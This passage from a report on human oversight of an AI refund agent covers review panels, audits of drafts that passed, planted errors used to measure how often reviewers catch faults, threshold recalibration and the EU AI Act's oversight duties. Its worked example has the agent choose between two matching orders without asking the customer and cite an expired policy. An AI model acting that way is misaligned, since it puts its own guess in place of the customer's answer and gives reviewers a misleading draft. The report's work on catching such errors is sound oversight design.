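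A single combined score hides what the reviewer needs to act on, because a score of 70% could come from two matching orders or from a document that wouldn't open. A weighted sum can also let strengths in one area cancel a fatal fault in another. For example, if the 60-day limit ended before the customer placed the order, the draft is wrong however closely repeated answers agree.

It is better to hide the combined score from reviewers, use it to sort their queue, and show them the facts that went into it. Faults serious enough to reject a draft on their own should not be counted in the score. For example, if software detects that the cited rule had already ended, it should return the draft to the agent whatever the score.

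### A review panel for the refund

The panel below shows together the problems with the refund draft from earlier sections. The customer ordered the boots on 12 October, they arrived on 17 October, and the agent wrote the draft on 1 December. The past results in it are invented.

| Line | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refund $120 for boots to the customer's card | Approve, edit or reject |
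| Choice the agent made | Two October orders match: boots and coat. The agent chose the boots without asking. | Ask the customer |
| Validity of the policy | The draft uses the 60-day limit, which ended on 1 October. A 30-day limit replaced it. | Open the new policy |
| Evidence found | Order record; old returns page | Open either one |
| Evidence missing | "Autumn sale terms" did not open (access denied) | Open it with a staff login |
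| Checks passed | The order exists; the refund equals the price paid; delivery was inside the limit on the cited page | |
| Not checked | Which order the customer meant; whether the cited limit applies; whether the boots were in the sale | Check these before approving |
| Past results | 90 of 120 audited drafts were right when several orders matched (current model) | |

The panel shows problems first because people in the web-agent and coding experiments often accepted work when its process looked reasonable or its tests had passed. For the same reason, the panel has no green ticks, and it lists what the checks left out directly below what they covered. It keeps every line even when there is nothing to report, with wording such as "no other matching orders found", so that reviewers can tell a clean result from a check that never ran.

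The shop can use past error rates to decide how closely to check this type of draft. At an error rate of 25%, a review is worth 0.25 × 0.6 × $200 = $30, well above its $10 cost. For customers with one recent order, an error rate of 3% would make a review worth only $3.60, so the shop could let those drafts through without review and audit a sample.

The panel takes longer to read than a percentage, and nobody has tested it. The shop should give it to some reviewers, keep the current screen for the rest, and compare the two groups' wrong approvals, wrong rejections and review times.

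### Audits and planted errors

If reviewers see only the drafts below the threshold, the shop will find errors only there, and the score will look better than it is. The shop also has to check a random sample of the drafts it passed to estimate how many errors get through. If it passes 1,000 drafts a month and audits one in 20, it will have 250 results after five months, enough to calculate a bound like the one above. The auditor should decide the case from the order and policy records before seeing the draft or its score.

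Audits measure how often the agent is wrong. To measure the catch rate, the shop needs drafts it knows are wrong, which it can make by planting errors. Zheng and colleagues provide a useful model. They wrote two versions of each paragraph, one that met the requirement and one that broke it, with the same structure and about the same length. Each planted error appeared equally often in parts that a question had covered and parts that it had not, so easy errors couldn't bias the comparison.

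They also asked people to write what they wanted changed. This matters because a person can reject a draft for an unrelated reason and miss the error. Even when people later said they had noticed the specific error, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time.

The catch rate depends on the type of error. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and one identified a statement that contradicted its source. The shop should therefore plant three types of error in drafts (wrong orders, replaced policies and missing sale exclusions) and report a catch rate for each. It should tell reviewers that planted errors exist and block those drafts from reaching customers. Planted errors should be rare, because frequent ones could make reviewers more alert than usual.

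The review rule depends on how often reviewers catch errors, and that rate may differ between high and low scores. The shop can test this by showing the same planted errors with a high score to some reviewers and a low score to others. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 50 errors when the score is 95% and 35 of the same 50 when it is 60%. The overall catch rate of 50% would be wrong for both scores. If another group catches 30 of those errors with no score shown, the high score is making reviewers miss errors. The shop should then hide the score and use it only for sorting.

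When the model, prompt, search tool or policy changes, the shop can correct any labels that a new policy has made wrong, rerun old cases through the new system and set the threshold again. Until it has enough results, it should review more drafts than the old threshold requires.

Thresholds can still work after some changes to the system. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, when many of the top results were different. The old thresholds still kept the average error rate within its limits, and the share of cases settled changed by at most six percentage points. Both tests used the same judge model, so they don't show whether a threshold would still work with a different one.

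### What European law asks of human oversight

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

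The article doesn't require a confidence score. A score could help people interpret an output, but an unlabelled "92%" would meet that duty poorly. Developers also have little official detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

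These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of the listed uses.

An agent that only drafts shoe refunds is probably not high-risk. But the classification depends on what a system does, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that "it is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis. If the agent also assessed which customers could buy on credit, the shop would need to reconsider the classification.

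The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires companies that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a reviewer, that plausibly includes access to the policy records and the power to refuse a draft.

The AI Act's provision on automation bias may be difficult to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the law doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning in the provider's manual about overreliance would do little to help a reviewer whose employer expects a decision every ten seconds.
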